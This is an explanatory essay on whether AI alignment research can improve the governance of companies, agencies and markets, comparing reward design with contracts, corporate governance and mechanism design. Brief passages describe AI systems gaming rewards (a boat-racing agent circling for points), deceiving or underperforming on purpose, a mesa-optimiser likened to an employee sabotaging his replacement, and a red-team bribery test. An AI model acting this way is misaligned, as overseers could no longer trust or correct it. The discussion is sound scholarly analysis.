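# Whether AI alignment research will improve the governance of human institutions

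## What alignment research is, and what it might do for institutions

Alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. This is hard because developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data and reward them for outputs that look good, rather than programming their behaviour line by line. A system can earn those rewards while doing something its developers never wanted.

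Some alignment researchers expect their work to improve the governance of institutions as well. An institution (a company, public agency, court, legislature or market, together with the rules that govern it) also has to get many people to serve goals they may not share, and institutions often fail at this. Here, a spillover is a benefit to the governance of institutions that comes from alignment research and goes beyond what was already known in economics, law and management. People disagree about whether such spillovers exist or will exist.

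### The main kinds of work

Most alignment research belongs to one of four kinds. Value learning researchers teach systems goals from human choices. People compare pairs of outputs, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which outputs people will prefer, and developers train the system to score well with that model. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways a weaker supervisor can judge work it could not do or fully check itself, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Evaluators and "red teams", who attack a system on purpose, test for misbehaviour such as deception or deliberate underperformance. Interpretability researchers search the numbers inside a model for traces of the concepts and reasoning that produce its answers.

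AI safety is a wider field than alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides it into four parts: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Only one heading in the main report's contents mentions institutions, and it concerns infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own. The contents don't list better government or better companies as goals in themselves. However, Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and accountability.

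### Principals, proxies and Goodhart's law

Much of the vocabulary that alignment researchers share with students of institutions is older than alignment research. One example is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. A mechanic, for instance, can tell whether a car's brakes need replacing when the driver cannot, and earns money by replacing them.

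A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Parents want their children to learn, and a ministry can use test scores as a proxy for learning. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe how political pressure and policy debates then tend to focus on raising the scores, while nobody states the wish for creative or well-rounded citizens.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once people or machines are rewarded for scoring well on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they handle will get many short calls, including some in which the employee hung up on the caller.

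Engineers meet the same problem when they tune a recommendation algorithm to maximise engagement and it traps users in compulsive scrolling. Edelman and colleagues trace this example through the institutions around the algorithm. A user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender system, then a count of daily active users at the company, then quarterly revenue in the market. Only the recommender is an AI system, so engineers could fix it completely and the company would still report daily active users to its investors.

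### Corporations as artificial agents

The comparison between institutions and AI systems predates most of today's alignment research. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, started from the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook, which says an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He argued that corporations meet this definition. A corporation owns property, signs contracts and sues in its own name, and it has goals and makes plans to reach them. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff, and some of its reasoning follows fixed business processes. As evidence that a large corporation is a distinct agent from the people inside it, he cited Apple's firing of its founder, Steve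 Jobs, in 1985.

Kuipers was just as firm that a corporation is not a person. It cannot feel shame or guilt, so the social pressure that restrains most individuals affects it much less. It can split, merge and own other corporations, and "dummy" companies can hide who is responsible for what.

The goal of a for-profit corporation is usually given as shareholder value, and Kuipers examined the legal basis for this. The court in *Dodge v. Ford* (1919) held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court found that the directors of craigslist had failed in their duty to a shareholder, eBay, by protecting the company's culture at the cost of its share value. Yet the corporate goal is less fixed than many managers suppose. Several legal scholars maintain that boards may also weigh the interests of employees, customers and the community,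 and Kuipers concluded that this is legal for a going concern as long as the board can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interest.

In his closing list of what each field contributes, Kuipers credits AI with the insight that artificial entities, including corporations, can be intelligent agents. But the point a reformer could act on, that the law already allows corporations to pursue goals other than profit, came from lawyers. The textbook definition of an intelligent agent is also very wide (a thermostat arguably meets it), so the fact that corporations meet it gives little guidance on which methods for governing AI would work on them.

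Later writers went further. A 2020 blog post claimed in its title that *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's. Edelman and colleagues want researchers to align AI systems and institutions at the same time, because an AI system that follows its operator perfectly can still do harm when the operator's goals clash with other people's. For example, a trading bot might obey the letter of financial regulations while violating their spirit. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about that separate lasting values from passing impulses and record the reasons behind them. In a comparison table, they describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

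### Three forms of spillover, and what would count as evidence

A spillover could reach an institution as an idea, as a procedure or as a tool, and each would need different evidence.

An idea here means a concept or a theorem. Suppose a mathematician working on AI proved how far one can optimize a proxy before doing so starts to harm the real goal. A health ministry could use the result to decide how large a bonus to tie to waiting-time figures, even if it had no AI systems.

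A procedure is a method that people carry out themselves. For example, a building regulator who lacks the expertise to check a bridge design could have two engineers argue for and against it, following rules that researchers first developed for debates between AI systems.

A tool is an AI system that someone uses inside the institution, such as one that reads every contract a city signs and flags unusual ones for a human auditor. If the tool is useful only because modern language models read well, the credit belongs to AI progress in general. Alignment research deserves part of the credit only if the tool would have worked worse without that research, for example by hiding its mistakes or telling the auditor what he wanted to hear.

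Anyone who claims a spillover has happened should be able to name the method and the institution that used it. They should also be able to show a measured improvement over the institution's earlier performance or over that of similar institutions in the same period. The method also has to contain something that the institution's own disciplines had not already supplied.

That last requirement is probably the hardest for most claims to meet. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists a line of research called "mild optimisation", which tries to avoid Goodhart's law by getting AI systems to "satisfice", or stop at good enough, rather than maximise. A hospital manager might find this advice useful, but the word "satisfice" comes from Herbert Simon, who introduced it in the 1950s and had made his name by studying how administrative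 organisations make decisions. A hospital that adopted the idea in its general form would be using a concept that management already had. The debate procedure faces a similar problem, since courts have for centuries let opposing lawyers argue before a less informed judge or jury. It would have to supply a specific rule that makes judges more accurate than ordinary adversarial argument does.

This standard is arguably too strict. Concepts sometimes change how officials think without leaving anything to measure, and requiring named institutions and numbers would miss that influence. The claim is also largely about the future, so a lack of cases today doesn't refute it. These are good reasons to keep the question open, but they aren't evidence that alignment research has already improved governance.

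### Traffic in the other direction

Much of the borrowing so far has gone from the study of institutions to alignment research. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), on the governance of AI in companies, draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's governance principles, which she derived from communities that manage shared resources, and on the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between inclusive and extractive institutions. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) recommends boundaries, rules, feedback and monitoring for AI systems, and acknowledges that this response is "neither novel nor original", because human societies have governed self-interested agents that way for millennia.

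The most concrete borrowing is in *Institutional AI* (2026), which assumes that alignment cannot rely on AI agents' internal workings once the agents become strategically competent. It proposes a "governance graph", an explicit map of an institution's rules. The graph's measurable features include how far penalties escalate and which paths return an offender to good standing. The paper tests such graphs in simulated Cournot markets, a standard economic model in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. It measures collusion, welfare and harm to consumers under different regimes of monitoring and sanctions.

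This study is stronger evidence than an analogy because it has a named method and measured outcomes. But the market was simulated and its firms were AI agents. The model of competition and the logic of sanctions came from economics and law, so the study shows institutional theory being applied to AI.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) observes that few institutional arrangements for AI alignment have been tried at scale. One arrangement it discusses is a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, under which governments would define the outcomes they want and license private regulators to develop ways to audit and enforce them.

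Alignment research may improve some of the ideas it draws on. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes systematically comparing institutional arrangements in populations of AI agents, and expects the comparisons to teach us about the institutional foundations of collective intelligence as well as about AI. That would be a spillover, but the research is still only a proposal.

### How many people work on it

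Very few alignment researchers work on institutions directly. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time staff worked in a category called "Aligning what?" in the twelve months to 30 November 2025. Those listed include Richard Ngo, the AI Objectives Institute, and Jan Kulveit, who writes on hierarchical agency, the study of agents made up of other agents.

The category is broader than institutions. Its page, *Aligning what?*, covers AI-assisted institutions and economic and cultural systems, but also interactions between people and AI and the competing drives within one AI system. The stated aim is to turn alignment into "a mature science for managing the transition to an AGI civilization". Better courts or ministries could result, but they are not the purpose, so the effort spent specifically on spillovers is presumably smaller than the estimate.

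The number is rough. The surveyors describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all the work they cover, and spent about two hours on each entry. They left out policy and legislation, where a political scientist would look first. A commenter from the company AE Studio also reported that the entry on its work contained three invented titles, apparently generated by a language model. The figure is now ten months old, and the field grows about 20 percent a year by the survey's estimate.

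*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety research at about 600 full-time equivalents, which would make the category roughly 0.8 to 1.7 percent of the total. The two counts are hard to reconcile, since Arb Research gives more than 500 "in some sense" for routine post-training work at AI companies alone. Several other categories in the survey are also close to the subject, including one on whose values AI should follow (5 to 15) and one on fitting AI to existing human practices and institutions (5). Some people and groups appear in more than one category, so adding the figures together would overstate the effort.

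So few researchers could hardly have produced many tested reforms by now, which makes the shortage of examples weaker evidence against the idea than it would be after decades of well-funded attempts. Alignment research can also help institutions without being intended to. A theorem about proxies, for example, applies to any ministry or company that meets its assumptions, though someone still has to check whether a real one does.

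## The case that AI systems and institutions share one theory

The spread of ideas from alignment research to governance would be easiest to explain if AI systems and institutions had the same underlying problem. A theorem about one would then hold for the other, and alignment researchers could help a ministry or a company without having studied one. The two problems would need to have the same parts, related in the same way, and a shared vocabulary of principals and proxies doesn't establish that they do.

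### Incomplete contracts

The most detailed comparison is *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a law professor. The paper compares the rewards developers give AI systems with the contracts people sign with each other.

Economists measure real contracts against an ideal, the complete contingent contract. It specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and a court or someone else enforces it. Such a contract would align the agent with the principal perfectly, but people can almost never write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

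In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error from a score. The reward function, the rule that assigns a score to each action in each situation, is the counterpart of the contract, and it has gaps too. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. The system earned more points by circling the objects that gave them, and it never finished the course.

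Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched the known reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in rewards. These examples illustrate the main matches:

| Why there is a gap | In a contract | In an AI system's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of everything | A catering contract has no clause about power cuts | A cleaning robot loses no points for leaving a floor slippery |
| Covering every case costs too much | Lawyers leave out unlikely disputes | Engineers leave out rare situations |
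| Nobody can verify or express what they want | A court can't check how hard someone tried | Engineers know no way to teach "be considerate" |
| The designers expect to learn more | Both sides plan to renegotiate | Developers plan to revise the reward after testing |
| Someone benefits from the gap | A seller keeps quiet about a risk | Developers withhold information in training so that the system copes better elsewhere |

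The last row is the weakest match, because engineers and machines don't bargain over a reward the way two companies bargain over a contract. Even so, the two researchers concluded that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. They think developers should look for the incomplete reward that works best, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

### The employee, the robot and the vase

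Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Suppose it earns one point per box and can carry ten an hour along the straight path. After training, someone puts a vase of water on that path. Going around the vase would cut the robot's rate to nine boxes an hour, so it stays on the straight path and breaks the vase.

Now suppose an employee does the same job for $2 a box. Her pay gives her the same incentive, because she would earn $20 by walking through the vase and $18 by walking around it. She still walks around it, because she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed, and she expects this to be worse than losing $2. Lawyers call the unwritten part of her agreement an implied term. Implied terms can come from courts or custom, and both sides can rely on them even if neither thought about vases when they signed.

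A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't solve the robot's problem. If the boxes held urgent equipment for trauma patients, nobody would mind if the robot broke the vase, unless perhaps the patients thought it was sacred. The employee handles such cases by predicting what the people around her would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to make the same predictions and to count condemnation against an action. They consider this separate from learning what individuals prefer, because a norm comes from the behaviour of a whole group.

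Corporations fall somewhere between the robot and the employee. Kuipers observed that a corporation can't feel shame or guilt, so it has only the employee's financial reasons for sparing the vase, such as avoiding a lawsuit or lost customers. This structural likeness suggests that a regulator shouldn't count on unwritten norms to restrain a company unless someone can make it pay for breaking them. But lawyers and economists hardly needed AI research to learn that, and the 2018 paper's lessons are for AI researchers.

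One of those lessons is the old result that when a contract can't cover everything, it is sometimes best to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the consequences of whatever the contract left out. For an AI system that tags photos on a social network, the equivalent would be to reward it for the network's growth, advertising revenue and press coverage as well as for correct tags. Offensive tags would then lower its score even if nobody had listed them in advance.

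Another idea from alignment research, about signals, is a better candidate for use in institutions. A badly aligned system has more to lose from human intervention than a well aligned one, because people will overrule more of what it would have done. So a system's willingness to ask for human input might be evidence that it is well aligned, and a board could in principle judge a chief executive the same way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted that a system could ask often about harmless matters and never about important ones, and an executive could do the same. The reasoning is also not original to alignment research, since it adapts Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which employers treat education as a sign of ability because it is harder for less able applicants to get.

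The two researchers take seriously one difference between employees and AI systems. People have goals of their own before anyone hires them, while an AI system gets its goals from its designers, so in principle its goals match theirs. The researchers answer that a mistake in the reward creates the conflict. Once developers have trained a system on the wrong reward, each side pursues its own goals even when this makes the other worse off. That seems to describe the problem correctly, but the difference matters more when choosing a remedy, because developers can retrain a system, while an employer can't retrain an employee's desires.

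### The comparison with corporate governance

Lawyers have drawn the same parallel at the level of the whole company. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who called the alignment problem "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". Investors who hand their money to managers can give them some rules but can't write one for every situation, and programmers have the same problem with AI systems.

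Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. A user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which sales methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work on to other agents. Investors face versions of all these questions, and courts have a large body of law on what an agent owes a principal who gave vague instructions.

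However, Kolt finds that the analysis of the problem carries over from companies to AI better than the remedies do. Companies rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and he argues that these may not work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If remedies can fail to carry over despite the shared structure, those that work on AI agents can presumably fail on managers too.

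### Agents made of agents

The comparisons so far have one principal and one agent. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Jan Kulveit set up at Charles University in Prague and announced in 2022, starts from agents made up of other agents. A company, for example, consists of departments, which consist of people. Kulveit calls this pattern hierarchical agency, the larger agent a "superagent", and its parts "subagents".

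Kulveit counts something as an agent if the shortest useful description of it mentions goals and beliefs, a test he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, it is much quicker to say that a cat is chasing a mouse than to describe the physics of the cat. By this test, a company is usually an agent and a crowd in a shopping mall usually isn't. A superagent need not be stronger than the agents that make it up. Kulveit gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency but not much, in the comments on his 2024 essay *Hierarchical Agency*, most of which is an edited conversation with the AI model Claude.

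Game theory is the mathematics of agents whose results depend on each other's choices. It works well for what the Prague group calls horizontal relations, such as those between two companies setting prices or two states deciding whether to arm. Kulveit thinks nobody has anything as good for vertical relations, which are those between a whole and its parts.

Kulveit explained why in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, using the example of a cult. The members seem to have lost some of their ability to act for themselves, and the cult has gained it. But the members want whatever the cult wants, so a model based on their utility functions (formulas that score outcomes by how much a person wants them) contains no conflict. A company that tries to make its staff more loyal raises a milder form of the same problem, because most models take people's preferences as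 given.

Existing tools cover some of this. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, describes how the parts shape the whole. Its result, however, is a decision or a contract, which can't try to change the people who agreed to it. Market models describe influence in both directions, because traders set prices and then respond to them. But traders in these models can do little except buy and sell, while real colleagues also advise each other and make side deals.

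The missing formalism would have to represent the whole and its parts with the same type of mathematical object. The same mathematics would then apply at each level, from employees to a company to an industry association, and Kulveit calls such a theory "scale-free". It would have to assign beliefs and goals to its objects, including goals about other levels, such as a company's goal of having loyal staff. It would also have to be rich enough to describe real situations, such as a team and a company competing for the loyalty of the same people. Kulveit most hopes for a formal definition of what it means for a superagent (the whole) to be kind to its subagents (the parts).

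He may be underrating what economists already have. Principal-agent models are vertical, because one party sets the terms for the other. But economists also have models in which the members of a coalition bargain with each other while the coalition competes with outsiders, and they have applied these to cartels and research alliances. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group acknowledges that several fields have partial answers. The cult is still not an easy case, because the economic models generally keep the members' preferences fixed.

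In the interview Kulveit also extended the argument to states. A government that depends on its people's work has to treat them fairly well, while one funded by oil or diamonds can neglect them, so countries rich in natural resources should on average be less democratic. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are both resource-rich and democratic. Kulveit replied that it may matter whether decent institutions or the resources came first. The mechanism is plausible, but political scientists have debated it for decades as the "resource curse", and hierarchical agency doesn't yet add a prediction of its own.

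### Dividing a cake

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a more specific theory called coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. These keep their own goals and cooperate through rules that give each of them a reason to be honest. The theory is an alternative to the usual view that a rational agent maximises a single utility function. Ngo uses a cake as an example to show what goes wrong when a group tries to maximise one.

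Suppose Alice and Bob have to share a cake, and each cares only about their own share. Both value cake linearly, which means that half a cake is worth exactly half as much to them as a whole one. If Alice gets a fraction x, her utility is x and Bob's is 1 − x. The usual way to combine the two is a weighted sum, with a weight of w for Alice and 1 − w for Bob:

w·x + (1 − w)·(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)·x

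If w is more than one half, this total grows with x, so the group gives Alice the whole cake. If w is less than one half, Bob gets all of it. If w is exactly one half, the total is one half whatever the value of x, so the group is indifferent between an equal split and giving everything to one person. No choice of weights makes the equal split the single best option. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under fairly mild conditions, a group that maximises expected utility has to use a weighted sum, so it can't avoid this result by choosing a different formula.

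The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, does favour the equal split. It multiplies together each person's gain over what they would get if the talks broke down, and picks the outcome with the largest product. If both would get nothing without an agreement, giving one person a share x and the other 1 − x makes the product x(1 − x). This is zero when one person takes everything and largest, at one quarter, when each gets half.

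The example assumes that pleasure rises in proportion to the amount of cake and that Alice and Bob have equal fallbacks. If each extra slice gave less pleasure than the one before, and the two had the same tastes, an equally weighted sum of their pleasure would also favour sharing. Now suppose that Alice would get 40 percent of the cake if the talks failed and Bob would get nothing. The product is then (x − 0.4)(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.7, so Alice gets 70 percent. Likewise, a company that used Nash's rule for its pay talks would favour whichever side had the better fallback.

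Both methods also depend on information about what people want, and people can lie about it. A rule is incentive compatible if everyone does best by telling the truth. The weighted sum fails this test badly if the group relies on people's own reports of how strongly they want cake, because whoever exaggerates most gets all of it. Nash's rule isn't affected by that lie, because multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten doesn't change the best split. But Alice could still gain by claiming a better fallback than she has.

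Some auctions give bidders no reason to lie about what an item is worth to them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two laboratories bid for a week on a shared microscope, which is worth $800 to the first and $600 to the second. If both bid honestly, the first wins and pays $600. It would still have paid $600 if it had bid $700, and it would have lost the week if it had bid $500.

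Ngo proposes to build coalitional agents out of markets, auctions and votes. Researchers have already used markets and auctions to model a single mind, and Filan raised two examples with Kulveit. In "logical inductors", simple traders bet against each other on whether mathematical statements are true. In "bounded rational inductive agents", small agents bid for control of the next action and receive the reward that follows. Each agent also gets an allowance, so a long run of bad luck doesn't permanently exclude it.

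Getting people to vote honestly is harder. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when a vote can select any of three or more options, every rule except dictatorship sometimes gives a voter reason to vote tactically, unless the rule leaves part of the result to chance.

All of this belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people produce a wanted result. A government that auctions radio frequencies already knows that auctions can reward honesty. Coalitional agency could add something if it explained how to combine the methods inside one organisation, which is still an open question. For example, it might explain which of a ministry's decisions to settle by vote and which by an internal market.

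### Objections to a theory for every scale

A theory that holds at every scale may leave out what matters most at each one. For example, a company can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt it in that time, while a government facing an election in two years has less reason to start something its successors will finish. Similarly, ants in a colony cooperate largely because natural selection acts on the colony as a whole, which does little to explain how millions of unrelated people run a country together. An adviser to a company or a government needs to know about its competitors, its elections and what its members believe, and a theory general enough to cover ants and states would have to leave all that to other fields.

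One commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* similarly suspected that the culture of alignment research makes people rely too heavily on formal theory. In economics, politics and psychology, mathematical models address parts of a system, and people understand the whole by combining many tools. Kulveit replied that a mathematical specification of how values may change would hold up better as AI systems become more intelligent. If he is right, AI developers have a good reason to want the theory, but a ministry has less reason because its officials won't soon become far more intelligent.

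A more basic objection is that the two problems differ in kind. A commenter on the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement claimed that the relation between developers and a single powerful AI system is far harder and more dangerous than any other relation on the group's map, and calls for different skills. On this view, stopping an employee from selling the lab's code has nothing in common with building a system that is safe to run. The group expects these problems to interact strongly, but they could do so with little structure in common, and a theorem about one would apply to the other only if they shared the relevant structure.

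A theory of how agents behave also doesn't settle how they should behave. An accurate model of cults would be as useful to a cult leader as to a regulator. Kulveit would like to define kindness and fairness formally, but people would still have to choose among the possible definitions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, note that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest on individuals' own utilities alone, so a society has to judge collectively which values to pursue. In the cake example, Nash's rule gives Alice 70 percent if her fallback is 40 percent, whether or not she deserves that fallback.

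### Formal results so far

Researchers haven't agreed on any formalism for agents made of agents. In 2024, Kulveit described his group's search for one as a "moonshot" and didn't claim to have found one. He thought the most promising starting point was active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain uses the same machinery to predict what it will sense and to act so that the predictions come true.

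Ngo and his co-authors Lee and Kondor took a formal step in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They describe each agent by a "belief", which is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a welfare function, which measures how good each outcome is for that agent. The group's belief is a logarithmic pool. To compute it, one raises each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. A member does at least as well in the group as alone if

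E_Pᵢ[Wᵢ] ≤ E_P[Wᵢ]

Here Pᵢ is the member's own distribution, P is the pool, Wᵢ is the member's welfare and E is the expected value. If this holds for every member, the group is "unanimously compositional". The main existence theorem is that for any group size of two or more, some combination of beliefs, welfare functions and weights makes every member strictly better off.

For example, suppose two newspaper editors, each choosing alone, would lead with a flood 60 percent of the time. The first would choose a robbery 30 percent of the time and a football match 10 percent, and the second would do the reverse. With equal weights, the pool gives the flood about 63 percent and the other two stories about 18 percent each. If both editors care only about getting the flood on the front page, both gain, whereas a simple average of their probabilities would leave the flood at 60 percent.

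This fits a neural network whose probabilities determine what it produces. In an institution, a belief is more often a forecast, and pooling forecasts could raise everyone's expected welfare just by making the forecasts more optimistic. The theorem also proves only that suitable groups exist, so a minister who wants to merge two agencies would have to know whether those two agencies form a suitable group.

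*From Firms to Computation*, by Michael Harré, is closer to real organisations. It extends the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to companies with both human and AI workers. The original equation splits a change in average performance into the effects of competition between groups and within them. Harré adds separate terms for people, AI agents and the interaction between the two. The equation makes no assumptions about causes, as he points out, so a manager can't use it alone to predict which rule would work.

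Harré also works through a more practical example with two prisoners. Each serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, he goes free and the other serves three years, so defecting always saves a year. Harré has the institution keep a count, k, of each player's defections and add λk years to a defector's sentence, where λ sets the severity. Once λk is more than one year, defecting adds more time than it saves, whatever the other player does. If λ is six months, this happens when a player's count reaches three.

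That gives an exact threshold, but the rule is graduated sanctions, one of Ostrom's principles. The paper's case studies also apply her principles in hindsight. For example, Amazon's scheduling software gave some workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which Harré blames partly on the workers having no say in its design. Participation by those affected is another of Ostrom's principles.

Neither of these 2025 results has given a real institution a recommendation it didn't already have. Nor has *Institutional AI* (2026), which tested AI agents in simulated markets. Even a modest recommendation could be useful. For example, a hospital group might use a theorem about pooling to decide how much weight to give each hospital's demand forecast. To count as a spillover, those weights would have to produce more accurate forecasts than existing statistical methods.

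## What alignment methods require and institutions lack

Developers have far more power over an AI system than anyone has over a company or a government. They can read every number inside a model, copy the model, restore it to an earlier state, and keep changing it until it behaves differently. Even if AI systems and institutions have the same underlying problem, a method that depends on these powers may be useless to an institution.

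### A challenge to alignment researchers

The 2020 post *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment*, published on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, makes the most direct case for applying alignment methods to institutions. It starts from amplification, a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano. A person with several AI assistants can do more than any of them could alone, so developers can train a stronger assistant to imitate the whole team, and then repeat the process. Hiring staff also lets one person accomplish more, so the post treats running a company as a special case of amplification.

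The author therefore claims that a scheme for aligning the parts of an AI system should also work on a company's employees, "or there should be a clear reason it breaks down". The claim concerns parts that engineers can't see into. Such a part could be a "mesa-optimiser", which pursues a goal of its own that training happened to produce. The post compares this to an employee who destroys documentation so that the company can't replace him. Companies have long dealt with such employees, so the author suggests that AI researchers study how. Researchers could also test an alignment scheme by running a real company under it, which would be safer than testing it on a powerful AI system.

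The post includes a simple model of why supervision in companies fails. Suppose some engineers find a way to get more clicks. A senior executive who cares about the whole company could commission user research and learn that fairly clickable posts add value but maximally clickable ones destroy it. She wouldn't need to understand the software. But she would find it harder to judge an ethics researcher's report that the original product does harm. She may not know whether a better product is possible, or whether the researcher is attacking a politically weak team to take some of its credit.

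The executive also has incentives of her own. In the post's example, she owns 1 percent of a company worth $100 million. If she raises its value by 1 percent, she gains only $10,000. If she instead takes over a colleague's 1 percent by destroying 1 percent of the company's value, she owns 2 percent of $99 million and gains $980,000. Honest work pays slightly better in a second case, where she gains $50,000 by raising the company's value by 5 percent or $45,000 by destroying 5 percent of it to increase her share to 1.1 percent. The author admits knowing little about business and having no idea which numbers are realistic.

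### The wormhole reply

One commenter doubted that a future paper on AI safety would do much for corporations in a world without computers. Many alignment techniques require someone to write arbitrary mathematical expressions into the system's goals. Others require more or better work than humans could produce, or the ability to monitor the system's thoughts or copy the system. Anyone who could do all this to people would more or less be able to program human brains, and would then face the AI alignment problem again in a form that raises worse ethical problems.

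The commenter gave the example of arithmetic. Engineers can easily build a processor that adds numbers without getting bored or tampering with the result. Organising people to add numbers correctly is much harder, especially if the totals control something they care about.

The author answered that the post was meant to get anyone with a plan for aligning AI to ask how the plan would work in a company, not to help anyone run a business. Machine learning systems, unlike processors, make mistakes in situations that differ from their training, and thinking of their parts as employees might reveal where a plan would fail. The commenter objected that two AI designs can behave differently and still correspond to the same arrangement of people, in which case the comparison must be wrong about at least one of them. The author conceded that many designs have no clear counterpart in a company and limited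 the claim to designs with opaque parts.

Under this answer, a reformer would lose much of what they want, because the company becomes a test site for AI plans and the benefit goes to AI developers. Companies could still benefit indirectly, since a scheme that passed the test would have worked in a real company, but nobody in the thread named one that had. The wormhole reply, on the other side, applies better to procedures and tools than to ideas, since people can use a theorem about a system without having power over it.

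### What each method needs

One can check each method by listing what its users must be able to do to the system, then asking whether anyone can do that to a company, a public agency or a market. This check combines the author's challenge with the commenter's reply.

| Method | Power it needs | Company | Public agency | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward | Score behaviour many times and alter the system each time | Partly: managers set pay and dismiss people, but can't rewrite what they want | Less: civil service rules often restrict bonuses and dismissals | Only from outside, through taxes, subsidies and rules |
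| Inspecting internals | Read the process behind each decision | Files and messages, but not thoughts | The same, and the law may open records to the public | Prices and published accounts, but not traders' reasons |
| Rerunning with one detail changed | Restore the system to exactly the same state | No: staff remember the first run | No, though pilot schemes can compare districts | No, though economists can compare regions |
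| Copying | Duplicate the system with its skills and motives | The rulebook, but not the people | The procedures, but not the officials | The trading rules, but not the traders |
| Adversarial testing | Stage realistic temptations repeatedly, without warning or harm | Partly | Partly, within legal limits | For single sellers, but not for the whole market |
| Limiting impact | Measure how far the system has changed the world, and penalise it | No, though boards cap spending | No, though laws and budgets limit its powers | No, though exchanges can halt trading |

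Training a model on a reward works very differently from paying employees bonuses, though the two look similar. Developers calculate how a tiny change to each of the model's billions of numbers would affect its score, then adjust them all slightly to raise it. A manager who wants better customer service can't do this calculation for her staff. She can change the bonus, wait a year, and guess whether the bonus or something else made the difference.

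Rerunning a system can show what caused a particular decision. To find out whether a model that screens job applicants favours men, developers can submit the same CV twice with only the name changed, because the model has no memory of the first copy. A human recruiter would notice the repetition, so economists send matched CVs to many different employers instead. This measures discrimination across a labour market fairly well, but it can't establish why one recruiter rejected one applicant.

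Limiting impact came up in the 2020 thread. The commenter described an AI system with this reward:

R = B − λD

B is 1 if anyone presses the reward button at least once and 0 otherwise. D is the difference between the real world and a hypothetical world in which the system did nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The commenter asked how many people this system corresponds to and how one would arrange them in a corporation, and the author agreed that the comparison was no use here. The formula has two problems when applied to a food safety agency. Nobody can observe the world in which the agency did nothing, though researchers can sometimes estimate it years later. The agency also exists to have an impact, and the penalty would apply to preventing a thousand poisonings just as it would to bankrupting a thousand restaurants.

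### Adversarial testing, step by step

For example, a red team might put a model in charge of simulated tax returns and have a simulated taxpayer offer it a bribe. The test must look real, do no harm, and be repeated enough times to catch rare failures. Each attempt should also be independent of earlier ones, which developers can arrange by clearing the model's memory. Afterwards, they can retrain the model and repeat the same tests.

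Suppose the model takes the bribe in one of every 1,000 conversations. After 3,000 tests, the chance that the red team has seen it happen at least once is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Suppose a tax office has 200 human inspectors, each of whom would also take one bribe in 1,000. If undercover testers make each inspector one fake offer, their chance of catching anyone is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. To match the red team, they would have to make each inspector 15 offers, and the inspectors would probably hear about the tests well before the end.

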